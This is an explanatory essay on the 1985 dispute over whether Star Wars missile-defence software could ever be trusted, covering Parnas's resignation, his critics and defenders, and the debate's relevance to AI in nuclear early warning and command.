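# The Star Wars software debate and what it implies for AI in early warning and nuclear command

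## What was the Star Wars software meant to do?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme to find out whether a defence could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan announced it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and critics soon nicknamed it Star Wars because many of the proposed weapons would orbit the Earth. Computers would have had to run nearly all the battle. In 1985 computer scientists began to argue over whether anyone could trust the software, since nobody could test it under real conditions before a war. The argument has returned now that armed forces use or propose artificial intelligence (AI) in systems that detect a nuclear attack or carry a leader's orders.

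Before 1983 the United States had relied mainly on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. Reagan, in his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by intercepting missiles before they reached American or allied soil. He expected this to take "years, probably decades of effort". He ordered only research, with no decision to build anything.

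The attack that planners had in mind was very large. The Department of Defense, in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), considered cases ranging from fewer than 100 missiles to a simultaneous launch of more than 3,000, carrying over 30,000 warheads. David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years of work on software for military aircraft behind him, drew up a list of what the computers would have to do about it. According to Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Reagan's request called for software that could:

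1. warn of an attack quickly and reliably;
2. establish where the attack came from;
3. establish which places it was probably aimed at;
4. calculate the paths of the missiles;
5. coordinate the interceptions at every stage of flight, and decide which sensor or weapon was responsible for which target;
6. tell warheads from decoys;
7. control each weapon in detail;
8. judge whether each attempt to destroy a target had worked.

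Most of the tasks on this list fall under battle management, the software that turns sensor data into tracks, assigns weapons to targets and checks the results. Engineers call the sixth task discrimination.

### The flight of a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts almost all the way to its target. The length of each part of the flight determines how much time the software has to work.

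The boost phase comes first and lasts as long as the engines are firing. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives its length as three to five minutes for current missiles. The physicist Frederick Lamb gives two to five minutes in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026), his seminar slides on the missile shield that the United States now plans. The exhaust is bright and easy to see from space, and the missile is a large, fragile target. But an interceptor would have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach it, even in the comparatively easy case of a launch from North Korea, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*.

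When the engines stop, the missile releases a "bus", a small manoeuvring platform that drops off its warheads one after another, each on a slightly different path. The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the SDI on computing, assumed in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that each bus would carry about ten warheads, and expected future buses to release decoys as well. A defence that destroys the missile before this point destroys all of those objects at once. The Department of Defense estimated that the advantage could be 100 to 1 or more. But the Eastport group assumed that an orbiting weapon could reach only about 2,000 km, which covers about 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every missile rose from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the weapons in orbit could fire at them during boost.

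The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes. Warheads, decoys and debris coast through space together. Because there is no air to slow the lighter objects, a cheap decoy can follow the same kind of path as a heavy warhead. *SDI* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said the decoys might number in the hundreds of thousands.

The computers would also have to aim at where a target was going to be. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, an interceptor flying at 8 km per second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 km, and in that time the warhead moves 1,750 km. With a laser the delay shrinks to 13 milliseconds, but the warhead still moves about 91 metres. The software would therefore have to keep a history of each object's motion (a "track file"), predict the object's path from it, hand the file over when the object passed from one sensor's view into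 another's, and correct the interceptor's course in flight.

In the terminal phase, the objects fall back into the atmosphere, where air resistance separates the light objects from the heavy ones. By then less than a minute is left, and the Eastport group allowed for as little as 40 seconds. Missiles launched from submarines can be harder to defend against, because a short flight may have almost no midcourse phase.

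Planners responded to these limits by proposing several layers of defense. If each of three layers lets through 10 percent of what reaches it, the Department of Defense argued, only 0.1 percent gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Against 30,000 warheads, that still means 30 explosions. The calculation also holds only if each layer still stops 90 percent of what reaches it when the layer before it does badly. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a poor result early in the battle could overload the weapons assigned to the later phases.

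People would have had little part in this once the shooting began. Computers would have had a few minutes at most between detecting a launch and firing the first interceptors, and they might have had to fire hundreds or thousands. A person could raise the level of alert beforehand or authorise a whole class of weapon, and could perhaps pick from a set of prepared tactics for the terminal phase. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the system to run almost completely automatically once it went on alert.

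### Early warning, battle management and nuclear command

Three systems with different jobs are easy to confuse because they may share satellites and computers. Each can raise a false alarm by reacting to something that isn't there, or miss something that is. Designers can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common, so the design depends heavily on which error is worse.

Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect a missile attack and report it to commanders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American system uses two independent sources that rest on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to assess whether an attack is under way. Early warning systems do not fire weapons, but leaders who believe a false alarm might launch on warning, which means firing their own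 missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. That would start a nuclear war when no attack had taken place. If the system misses a real attack, leaders lose the time they would have had to respond. Sarah Mineiro, the founder of the consultancy Tanagra Enterprises, put that time at 25 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Without warning, leaders may also lose missiles and command posts before they know that a war has begun.

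In missile-defence battle management, by contrast, missing a warhead is plainly worse than raising a false alarm. The SDI's planners had mostly non-nuclear interceptors in mind, and the Eastport group noted that none of the space-based weapons it considered could do damage on the ground, so a false alarm during an attack mainly wastes ammunition. The Department of Defense was willing to accept that waste. It wanted a track on every credible object in midcourse, even if many of them turned out to be decoys. False alarms still matter, since an attacker sends decoys to use up interceptors, and in peacetime a defence that mistook a space launch for a missile might shoot down a rocket with a crew on board. But the American Physical Society estimated that one warhead over a major city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. The Eastport group thought that a purely defensive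 force might need less human control than an offensive one.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. Early warning feeds into NC3, and many lists count it as a part. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes their common purpose as ensuring authorised use while preventing unauthorised or accidental launches. In NC3, the equivalent of a false alarm is a launch that no one with the authority to order it intended, which could mean nuclear war, and the equivalent of a miss is a genuine order that never arrives. The risk of lost orders also does damage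 in peacetime, because an enemy who expects them to get lost has less reason to fear retaliation. For this reason, the Department of Defense states as American policy that the nuclear deterrent is only as effective as the command network behind it.

Specialists call this double demand "always/never". *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, applies it to the weapon itself, which must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. The department sets numerical limits for the "never" half. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million.

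Engineers meet these limits largely with physical barriers. A switch called a stronglink keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon, and lets it through only after receiving one particular pattern of pulses. Another part, the weaklink, breaks at fairly low levels of heat or shock, so that a fire disables the weapon before the stronglink can fail. Each added barrier helps with the "never" half of always/never but makes the "always" half harder to meet, because the barrier also has to work correctly when the order is genuine. The limits apply only to the hardware of a single weapon and don't cover the chance that a president gives a valid order because of a false warning.

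In practice the three systems overlap. The Eastport group expected sensors built for the SDI to serve the offensive forces too. It added that a warning from these sensors need not set off an automatic response and could give people more time to decide.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

The 1985 dispute was mainly about conventional programs, in which programmers write the rules the computer follows. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a simplified example of a program for detecting missile launches. A satellite sensor sweeps across the Soviet Union, region by region. The program records every source of radiation brighter than the threshold for a rocket booster, along with the region it lies in. It then compares the sweep with the previous two. If a source has appeared in the same region in all three sweeps, the program notifies the operator of a launch. If not, it drops the oldest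 sweep and starts again.

People chose both that threshold and the number three. With a lower threshold, the program would miss fewer launches but flag more fires and reflections. If it reports a burning oil well as a missile, an engineer can trace the mistake to a particular rule, change the rule and work out what else the change affects. This gets much harder as programs grow, and the SDI's would have been enormous, but the behaviour still comes from instructions that someone wrote.

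A machine-learned component gets its behaviour from data. To build a launch detector this way, engineers collect many sensor recordings and label each one "launch" or "no launch". They then set up a mathematical function, f(x, θ), where x is a recording and θ is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters, possibly millions of them. Training searches for the values of θ that minimise the function's average error on the labelled examples. The engineers then fix those values and feed in new recordings, and the function scores how much each one resembles a launch.

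Nobody wrote a rule about three sweeps, and the component may contain nothing that corresponds to one. If it reports the burning oil well as a missile, the usual remedy is to add examples of oil wells and train it again, which can also change its output on recordings it used to get right. Training can pick up patterns that no programmer knows how to describe, but it depends on the examples. When the data a component receives in use differ from its training data, which engineers call distribution shift, a low error in training may be a poor guide to how it will perform. Test firings can supply recordings of launches, but as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security pointed out in the CSIS debate, there is thankfully no set of examples for nuclear war.

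Real systems can combine the two. A learned component might score each flash of light, while a written rule sets the score at which the operator is alerted. The term "AI" can refer to either kind. The definition in American law that Mineiro read out at the debate covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and doesn't mention learning from data.

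### From the speech to the resignation

Shortly after his speech, Reagan ordered a technical study of missile defences. James C. Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led a team of more than 50 scientists and engineers. The study's fifth volume, on battle management, is dated October 1983, and the Department of Defense published an unclassified summary of the whole study in April 1984. The team found that new technologies justified a major research effort. It also expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware, and estimated that the software would need on the order of ten million lines of code.

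The Pentagon ran the programme through a new office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization. In 1985 the office appointed a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which reported as the Eastport Study Group. The panel was asked to propose a computing and communications solution for battle management and to recommend the research needed to achieve it. Parnas (1988), in an essay titled *SDI*, recalled that the organisation asked him to join in May 1985, at $1,000 a day, when he was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. The panel had ten members and met for 17 days that summer.

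Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985, before the panel finished its work, and submitted with his letter eight short essays explaining why he believed the software would not be trustworthy. The Los Angeles Times reported the resignation on 14 July in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. *American Scientist* printed the essays in full that autumn, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, reprinted them in December. On 3 December Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could have no confidence in such software, according to Michael Gordon's New York Times article *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985). The rest of the panel judged the software achievable and completed its report the same month, thanking Parnas among others.

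## Why did critics say the software could never be trusted?

Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to believe the software would work, though he did not try to prove that it would fail. In the eight essays he sent with his resignation, he wrote that large programs contain errors when first finished, and that programmers can make them reliable only by testing them in realistic conditions and repairing them in use. He argued that the SDI would allow neither realistic testing nor repair in use.

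### How software differs from other engineering

Buyers of most engineered products can expect the design to be right, but buyers of software expect bugs and often get a disclaimer instead of a warranty. Parnas thought even the best programmers could not avoid bugs, because the mathematics that other engineers rely on does not work for programs.

Older branches of engineering deal mostly with analog systems, which engineers describe with continuous functions. In a continuous function, a small change in the input always produces a small change in the output. If a bridge sags by 1 cm under ten tonnes and by 2 cm under twenty, an engineer can be confident about fifteen tonnes without testing that load. Engineers can therefore cover all the cases in between with a few tests and a check that every part stays within its normal range.

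A program is a discrete state system, which means that its memory jumps from one combination of values to the next. An engineer who tests it with inputs of ten and twenty may learn nothing about how it handles fifteen, because the program may treat fifteen as a separate case. In 2007 six F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii towards Japan. Their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line, which makes no physical difference to an aircraft. The pilots lost their navigation computers, their fuel readings and much of their communications, and had to follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. The historian Rebecca Slayton describes the incident in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (2014).

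Engineers can compensate for the lack of continuity by testing every state of a system, if it has few enough. Even a small program can have too many. A program that stores thirty yes-or-no values has about a billion possible states (2³⁰), and each additional value doubles the number. With sixty values, a machine that checked a million states per second would need more than 36,000 years to test them all.

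Computer hardware also has huge numbers of states, yet design errors in it are rare. Parnas attributed this to repetition, since manufacturers assemble a computer from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind exhaustively. Programmers seldom have a reason to write the same thing repeatedly, so they can't test software this way. He called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

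Programmers have two partial remedies. They can divide a program into modules simple enough for one person to analyse completely, and they can use mathematical logic, which handles functions whose values jump. Parnas favoured both. But a real system has so many modules that no one can follow all their interactions, and the logical formulas that described a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

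In practice, programmers rely on trial and error. A teacher once told Parnas that he taught students to "think like a computer" by writing down what the machine does first, then each later step in order. This works for small problems, but every branch and loop adds another way to reach the same point, and the programmer has to remember them all. If the machine must respond to outside events in whatever order they happen, or if several machines run at once, there is no single sequence to think through. Sooner or later the programmer makes a mistake. Companies still produce usable software because they spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. They release it when new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy the managers, without knowing that it is correct.

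People do trust software every day, which is the usual reply to the critics, but according to Parnas they trust it because so many others have already used it and run into its errors.

### What was peculiar to the SDI

Parnas listed six characteristics of the proposed battle management system and drew a consequence from each. In his 1990 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Reginald Adams reports that Parnas reduced his case to two reasons: nobody knew exactly what the software was supposed to do, and nobody could confirm that it did it. Four of the six characteristics relate mainly to the first reason and two to the second.

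The software would have to recognise missiles and warheads whose flight characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, and distinguish them from equally unfamiliar decoys. Programmers need to know these characteristics to decide how the program recognises a target, how often it reads the sensors and how it filters out noise. All fire-control software relies on assumptions about the enemy's weapons, but here the enemy could change some of these characteristics on the day of the battle, so Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".

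The computers would communicate over channels that the attacker would try to disrupt, and no one could predict which computers would still be working. Engineers can write "fail-soft" software, which keeps running at a reduced level when parts of the system break. Parnas had seen this succeed only when engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. Battle management met none of these conditions. Adding duplicate parts would not have solved the problem either. According to Adams, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that duplicates protect against independent breakdowns but not against a design mistake, which every copy shares.

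The SDI software would have had to meet hard deadlines, because a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the warhead has gone past. Many military programs face such deadlines, and engineers often meet them by working out the heaviest possible load and building a timetable for it into the program. But the SDI's load depended on how many objects the attacker launched, and its computing power on how many computers survived. Parnas concluded that unless engineers could work out the worst case, nobody could be confident that the program would keep up.

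The system would connect many kinds of sensors and weapons, most of which needed large programs of their own. Nobody yet knew what these devices would be like, and their makers would keep changing them separately for years after deployment. Parnas assumed that all software gets harder to build as it gets larger, as more of its parts change independently, and as it has more interfaces, the agreed points at which one program passes data to another. The SDI was an extreme case because, by every cost estimate, it would be the largest software project anyone had attempted.

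Slayton later explained this difficulty using what the software engineer Frederick Brooks called "arbitrary complexity". Programmers have to fit their software to whatever radars, weapons and chains of command people have set up, with no equivalent of the few universal laws that physicists can hope to find behind a complicated phenomenon. Brooks himself, however, told Congress that he saw no reason why engineers couldn't build the SDI's software.

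Parnas wrote that no one had ever put a large software system into service without extensive testing in realistic conditions. In military aircraft, whose testing he knew, even a minor software change requires extensive ground tests and then flights that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in combat. A comparable test of the SDI would have required something close to a full Soviet attack. He thought that without such a test, "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

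A missile attack would leave no time to repair the software. Armed forces often fix software in the field. Programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through changes of this kind. The F-22 pilots had clear weather and tankers to follow, and engineers corrected their software within 48 hours, but a missile attack would be over long before then.

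Each of these points combines a fact about software with a fact about the SDI. For example, all large programs become reliable through trial and error, but the SDI's purpose ruled out both the trial and the chance to correct the error. Parnas accepted that some large programs work. He told the senators that engineers could build reliable software if they knew all the requirements and could predict and control what it did, and he agreed that the telephone system met those conditions.

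The argument from unknown requirements is also weaker on its own than the argument about testing. Designers of air defences have always had to guess at enemy weapons, and they have corrected their guesses after the early battles of a war. The SDI was different because its designers would have had to guess and could not have corrected their guesses until after the war.

### Why better methods would not help

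Parnas had himself tested whether research could solve these problems. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to show that academic methods worked on real military software by building a second version of an existing Navy program for comparison. The project was supposed to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985.

The team had written complete and precise requirements, divided the program into modules and specified each one exactly. But according to Parnas, it had not yet shown that these methods lead to reliable code that is fast and compact enough to use. He also learned how much the methods depend on having built something similar before. For example, the team tried to isolate the mathematical model of the Earth's shape in its own module, so that engineers could change the model without touching the rest of the program. This was surprisingly hard because nobody had designed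 such a module before. Nobody had built any system similar to the one SDI needed for battle management.

Parnas concluded that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and added, "I don't expect the next 20 years of research to change that fact." That forecast, which ran until 2005, is less secure than the rest of his argument because it rested on his judgement of how his field was progressing. But in 2014 Slayton still held that nobody could develop trustworthy software of any practical size without using it and correcting the errors. She noted that software engineers who met in 2007 to look back on Brooks's argument about complexity agreed that it had held up.

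#### Artificial intelligence

The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported in November that the Pentagon was spending $600 million on an AI programme called Strategic Computing, and hoped one day to have a worldwide network of "thinking" computers that would monitor and deploy Star Wars weapons.

Parnas said people used the term AI in two senses. Some meant any use of computers on problems that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each program applied ordinary scientific methods to one specific problem, so there was no general technique that the SDI could use. Others meant rule-based programming, in which developers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write them into a program. He considered this dangerous because the experts' rules are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and developers keep adding new ones for cases that the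 old ones don't cover, until nobody can tell when the program will fail. Supporters always cited the same success, a program that worked out how to configure VAX computers, but Parnas had read that it had become extremely hard to maintain.

Discrimination, the task of picking out warheads from other objects coasting through space, raised a further problem. Parnas doubted that any human being could do this reliably, so programmers had no one to ask for the rules. That objection applies to rules that people write down. Machine-learned components don't depend on such rules, though his other objections may still apply to them.

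#### Automatic programming

Another proposal was for engineers to write only a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and let a computer produce the program. Parnas replied that "automatic programming" had always been a flattering name for a slightly more convenient programming language. In the 1940s, for example, Saul Gorn used the term for a system that punched the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code.

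If the specification given to a program generator sets out the procedure step by step, writing it is simply programming. If it describes only the desired result, the generator usually produced a program far too slow for hard deadlines, and people made mistakes in those specifications too. More basically, nobody had the information to write a specification for the SDI that anyone could trust, and a better program generator would not change that.

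#### Mathematical proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and did well-defined mathematical tasks. The SDI software, at ten million lines, would have been at least 20,000 times as long. The most practical verification techniques worked only for programs that do one thing at a time. In 20 years he had come across one attempt to prove that a program would still get the right answer after a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. He also doubted that anyone should rely on a long, complicated proof that only its author had read.

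Most of these limits come from the techniques of 1985, and research could change them, but the lack of a specification is a different kind of obstacle. If engineers specify the wrong behaviour for a decoy they have never seen, a flawless proof shows only that the program will follow that wrong specification. Parnas said he wouldn't know what a proof of the SDI software meant even if he had one.

### A conclusion about confidence

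Parnas's essay on the six characteristics ends by predicting that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". His point was that even if the software would work, nobody could know beforehand. In the abstract of *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), he explained that actual use could not verify that the software was correct.

He thought this was enough to defeat Reagan's plan, which was meant to free the country from its dependence on retaliation. A government that doesn't trust its shield has to keep its missiles, even if the shield would have worked. The argument therefore depends on that goal. Someone who only wants to make a Soviet attack harder to plan can accept much more doubt, and some defenders of the programme took that position.

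The argument also did not depend on demanding perfect software. Brooks had asked how good was good enough. Parnas answered in a letter to the magazine *IEEE Computer*, quoted by Adams, that "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is", and in particular to know that it would not fail catastrophically. He did not say how high the confidence had to be, or how many tests could provide it.

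Parnas sometimes went further. In his introduction he wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built", and he called the required properties of the software unattainable. His six points don't show that such a system is impossible to build, unless building it includes knowing that it works. They make a strong case that confidence in the software would be unjustified, but a weaker case that it would fail.

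### What Lin and Jacky added

Herbert Lin, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), raised the issue before Parnas did, in a paper that was circulating widely by February 1985, four months before the resignation. In its title, Lin asked whether military software for missile defence was "an insoluble problem", according to the MIT library's record for the version that replaced it, *Software for ballistic missile defense* (Lin, 1985). Jonathan Jacky's article "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" appeared in *The Atlantic* that June. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023), Jacky says he believes it was the first in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for the SDI. The article introduced general readers to software reliability and artificial intelligence, and reported the "wide-eyed claims" that people were making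 for AI.

Lin wrote for a wide audience too, in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American in December 1985. The summary under the title, that reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible", was more cautious than Jacky's headline. Adams takes several points from the article that make Parnas's argument more concrete.

One objection concerned the specification. "Shoot down Soviet missiles" doesn't specify how the program should tell a Soviet missile from another country's, or what it should do about a Soviet missile heading for East Germany. Programmers would have to settle such questions in advance, along with others that nobody had thought of. Some of these questions are political, so better intelligence about Soviet weapons would not answer them.

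Critics also pointed to systems that work well until they are busy. The World Wide Military Command and Control System, a communications network for American commanders, passed messages satisfactorily in routine operation, but its performance fell sharply when an exercise connected more regional centres to it. Testing the parts separately, or the whole system under a light load, would not have revealed this problem, and a missile defence would carry its heaviest load in its first battle.

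Lin's article also put the chance of introducing a new error while removing an old one at 5 to 50 percent. If each repair adds one new error with probability p, then clearing N errors takes about N/(1 − p) repairs, because programmers have to fix the new errors as well. For 1,000 errors, that is about 1,050 repairs at the low end and 2,000 at the high end. The process ends only if someone keeps finding the new errors, and programmers find many of them by using the system. A correction made after the last realistic test could therefore introduce an error that causes the system to fail.

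Lin reached much the same conclusion as Parnas. He wrote in *Technology Review* that, based on experience with other large programs, the public should perhaps have "very little" confidence in a system that no single person could understand and no one could test in operation.

### Why people listened in 1985

Computer professionals had given similar warnings in the late 1960s, when the United States was debating whether to deploy defences against ballistic missiles, but those warnings had little effect. Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013), a history of how physicists and computer scientists argued about missile defence, attributes the difference to what each profession could analyse.

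In the 1950s the government's leading science advisers saw that a missile defence would need very fast computers. They had no way to analyse the risks of relying on those computers, so they used physics to assess the radars and the missiles. A presidential panel under Jerome Wiesner examined Nike-Zeus, an early interceptor system, and found it "well designed from a data processing point of view". After that, computing went unmentioned for more than a decade, according to a review of Slayton's book *Arguments That Count* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

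Even critics of missile defence did not attack its software. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who opposed the SDI, saw no point in studying the programs because he thought physics alone would defeat the defence, as Strategic Studies Quarterly reports. The physicist Herbert York testified in 1969 that he had "grave doubts" that Safeguard, the system then under debate, would work. The first reason he gave was the contest between the defence and the attacker's decoys and tactics, as the Federation of American Scientists' *York Testifies on ABM* (1969) records. This argument was reasonable, since the quality of the software hardly matters if decoys can defeat the system. But it left computer professionals to raise the risk from software, and officials could easily dismiss them as pessimists.

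By the 1980s those professionals were taken more seriously. *Who Speaks For Science?*, a Science Codex article about a talk by Slayton, lists what had changed: computing had gained standing as a science, and its practitioners had mathematical models for analysing complex systems they hadn't worked on. They also sat on the Defense Department's expert panels, and when Parnas resigned from his, the New York Times reported it on its front page.

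Slayton calls the rules and codified knowledge that a profession brings to a new problem its "disciplinary repertoire", and Parnas's essays are a good example. If a programmer in 1969 said that big programs always go wrong, an official could blame bad luck or bad management. Parnas gave other scientists a reason they could examine for themselves, which was that programs have vast numbers of states and no continuity between them. He was also hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military, since he wrote that he had never objected to defence research. In his last essay he questioned the expertise of the panel he had left, saying that none of its members had built real battle management software and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued.

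By Slayton's account, the Pentagon knew about the software problem before Parnas raised it. *Arguments that Count*, a review by the political scientist Stephen Cimbala (2014), quotes her book as saying that software was "the dominant computing challenge from the very first Defense Department studies of Star Wars". Outside the Pentagon, critics had until recently largely overlooked the software, Time's *Computers* noted. In *The problem of missile defence*, another review of the book, Webber (2014) holds that the argument began to register with the Reagan administration only after Parnas resigned.

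Computer scientists had gained the authority to speak about Star Wars, but they disagreed on what to say. Slayton's earlier paper *Speaking as scientists* compares them with the physicists, who reached a measure of consensus on Star Wars by appealing to the laws of nature. The computing profession had no equivalent and remained split between theory and practice. Some of its most experienced system builders thought the ten million lines of code could be written.

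## What did the defenders of the programme answer?

The fullest answer came from the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, which accepted much of what he had written. In December 1985 it told the SDI office that software of this size would contain errors and that nobody could test a strategic defence at full scale except in a war. It expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines of error-free code. But it concluded that the software could be built with technology that could exist in several years, provided that the office chose the right architecture, meaning how the defence divides its work among satellites, weapons and computers.

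### Trusting a force that nobody has tested

The panel began with the nuclear missiles that the United States already had. Nobody could fire them all as a test, yet planners were confident that most would work. The panel gave two reasons for this confidence. The first was independence, meaning that a fault in one missile does not generally cause a fault in another. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly 80 percent of those missiles to do so in a war. The second was diversity, since the United States had bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and a Soviet countermeasure against one would leave the others.

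The panel estimated that a full defence would need no more hardware than one part of that force. It would be harder to test, however, because its parts would have to coordinate. When each part depends on information from the others, engineers can learn little about the whole by testing one part. The panel therefore recommended loose coordination, a design in which the parts of a defence work largely alone.

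The panel imagined "battle groups" of several sensor and weapon satellites, a few hundred kilometres apart. The satellites in a group would pool their measurements about every 10 milliseconds and pass a condensed picture up a chain of command, which might update its view of the whole battle about once a second. An army works similarly, since the commander-in-chief does not direct each soldier. The panel also thought this would work because missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals, so greater distances leave more time to coordinate. A weapon has no immediate need for information about events beyond its reach.

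Engineers could then test each group separately, feeding simulated attacks to the real computers on the ground and later in orbit. This answers part of Parnas's objection. Nobody can stage a full Soviet attack, but engineers can simulate the heaviest load one group could face, which is much smaller. The panel thought that simulation could largely replace traditional testing if engineers did it with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse". It wanted several independent simulators, so that each could expose mistakes in the others, and "red teams" to invent attacks.

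### What loose coordination would cost

The SDI office had commissioned ten preliminary design studies. In those that the panel reviewed, the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as something to add later, for less than 5 percent of the total cost. The panel called this the "applique approach", a term from the Fletcher study of 1983, which had warned against it. The approach leaves programmers to write whatever software the hardware requires, however complicated. The panel did not think anyone was likely to build most of these designs successfully.

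The panel also foresaw why managers would keep making this mistake. Hardware makes up most of the cost, so a clever program that needs slightly fewer weapons seems to save money. A programmer who objects can answer the dollar figure only with professional judgement. The panel advised the office always to choose the simplest software, even if that wasted weapons, because otherwise the country might get a cheaper system that "simply does not work".

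During boost phase, tight coordination mainly prevents two weapons from firing at the same missile while another escapes. In the panel's preliminary analysis and simulations, weapons that chose their own targets needed about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles. If the estimate is right, the extra shots are a small disadvantage compared with the benefit of a system that engineers can test.

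However, the estimate covers only the boost phase. The panel thought one kind of coordination was too valuable to give up in midcourse. Computers would project the warheads' paths and decide which warheads to attack first, so that no area received more than its terminal defences could handle. This requires information from the whole battle, and the panel admitted that it would be difficult to test directly and engineers would have to rely on simulations. The case for testing by parts is therefore weakest in midcourse, the longest phase of the flight.

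Later plans may also have been less decentralised than the panel wanted. Adams gives an estimate, based on a 1988 design, of 20.5 million lines of code for the first stage of the system, including 14.5 million for the command centre. That is a large share for a system whose parts were supposed to work mostly on their own, although some of the command centre's code may have had little to do with coordinating the battle.

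### Faults that every copy shares

Suppose a defence has 100 battle groups, and tests show that each works 80 percent of the time. If the groups fail independently, the number that work in a battle will average 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The number working would almost never fall below 60, so planners could trust the whole system based on tests of the individual groups.

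Hardware often fails independently like this, but every copy of a program has the same design mistakes, as Parnas had told the senators. If all 100 groups run one program, and a new kind of decoy triggers a fault in it, every group that meets the decoy will fail. If the chance of such an attack is q, the chance of losing the whole defence is at least q, whether there are 100 groups or 10,000. Testing the groups one at a time does not measure q, because testers can't include a decoy they haven't thought of, and the enemy has every reason to look for one.

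The panel's remedy was to have different companies supply the software for different groups, so that the companies would be unlikely to repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of the groups, and each program has a 5 percent chance of containing a fatal fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all four programs fail is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, and a fault in one program disables only a quarter of the defence. But if any fatal fault in one program would also be in the other three, the chance of losing the whole defence is 5 percent.

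The panel knew about this danger. It discussed a related method in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the computer compares their answers. It also asked for research into whether programmers' errors are highly correlated. Teams that share a specification will also share any error in it, and Parnas complained that nobody could write a reliable specification for this system. So loose coordination protects against breakdowns, battle damage and many coding mistakes, as long as different people write the programs. But it gives little protection if they all make the same wrong assumption about the enemy.

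### No law against it

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the critics were claiming more than their science could support. His *Computing for SDI* (July 1985) is a set of working notes, apparently for a letter to Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson. He wrote that "no law of computer science" prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. They could test the software in simulations more demanding than the real world, and use computers to check mathematical proofs that parts of it were correct. If existing techniques fell short, researchers could improve them while engineers developed the hardware. He added that many existing programs include code for emergencies too dangerous to stage, and that the enemy would also find its decoy software hard to debug.

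Parnas's case did not depend on such a law, though McCarthy was right that none exists. Parnas had argued that nobody would have good grounds for confidence in the software, and a proof provides such grounds only if the specification is right. McCarthy called the requirements "completely undetermined", because nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons, and he took this as a reason not to condemn the software in advance. But even after the equipment was chosen, programmers would not know what the enemy was going to do. McCarthy wanted programs that could adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, but to prove that such a program works, someone has to state how far those weapons might differ from what the designers expect.

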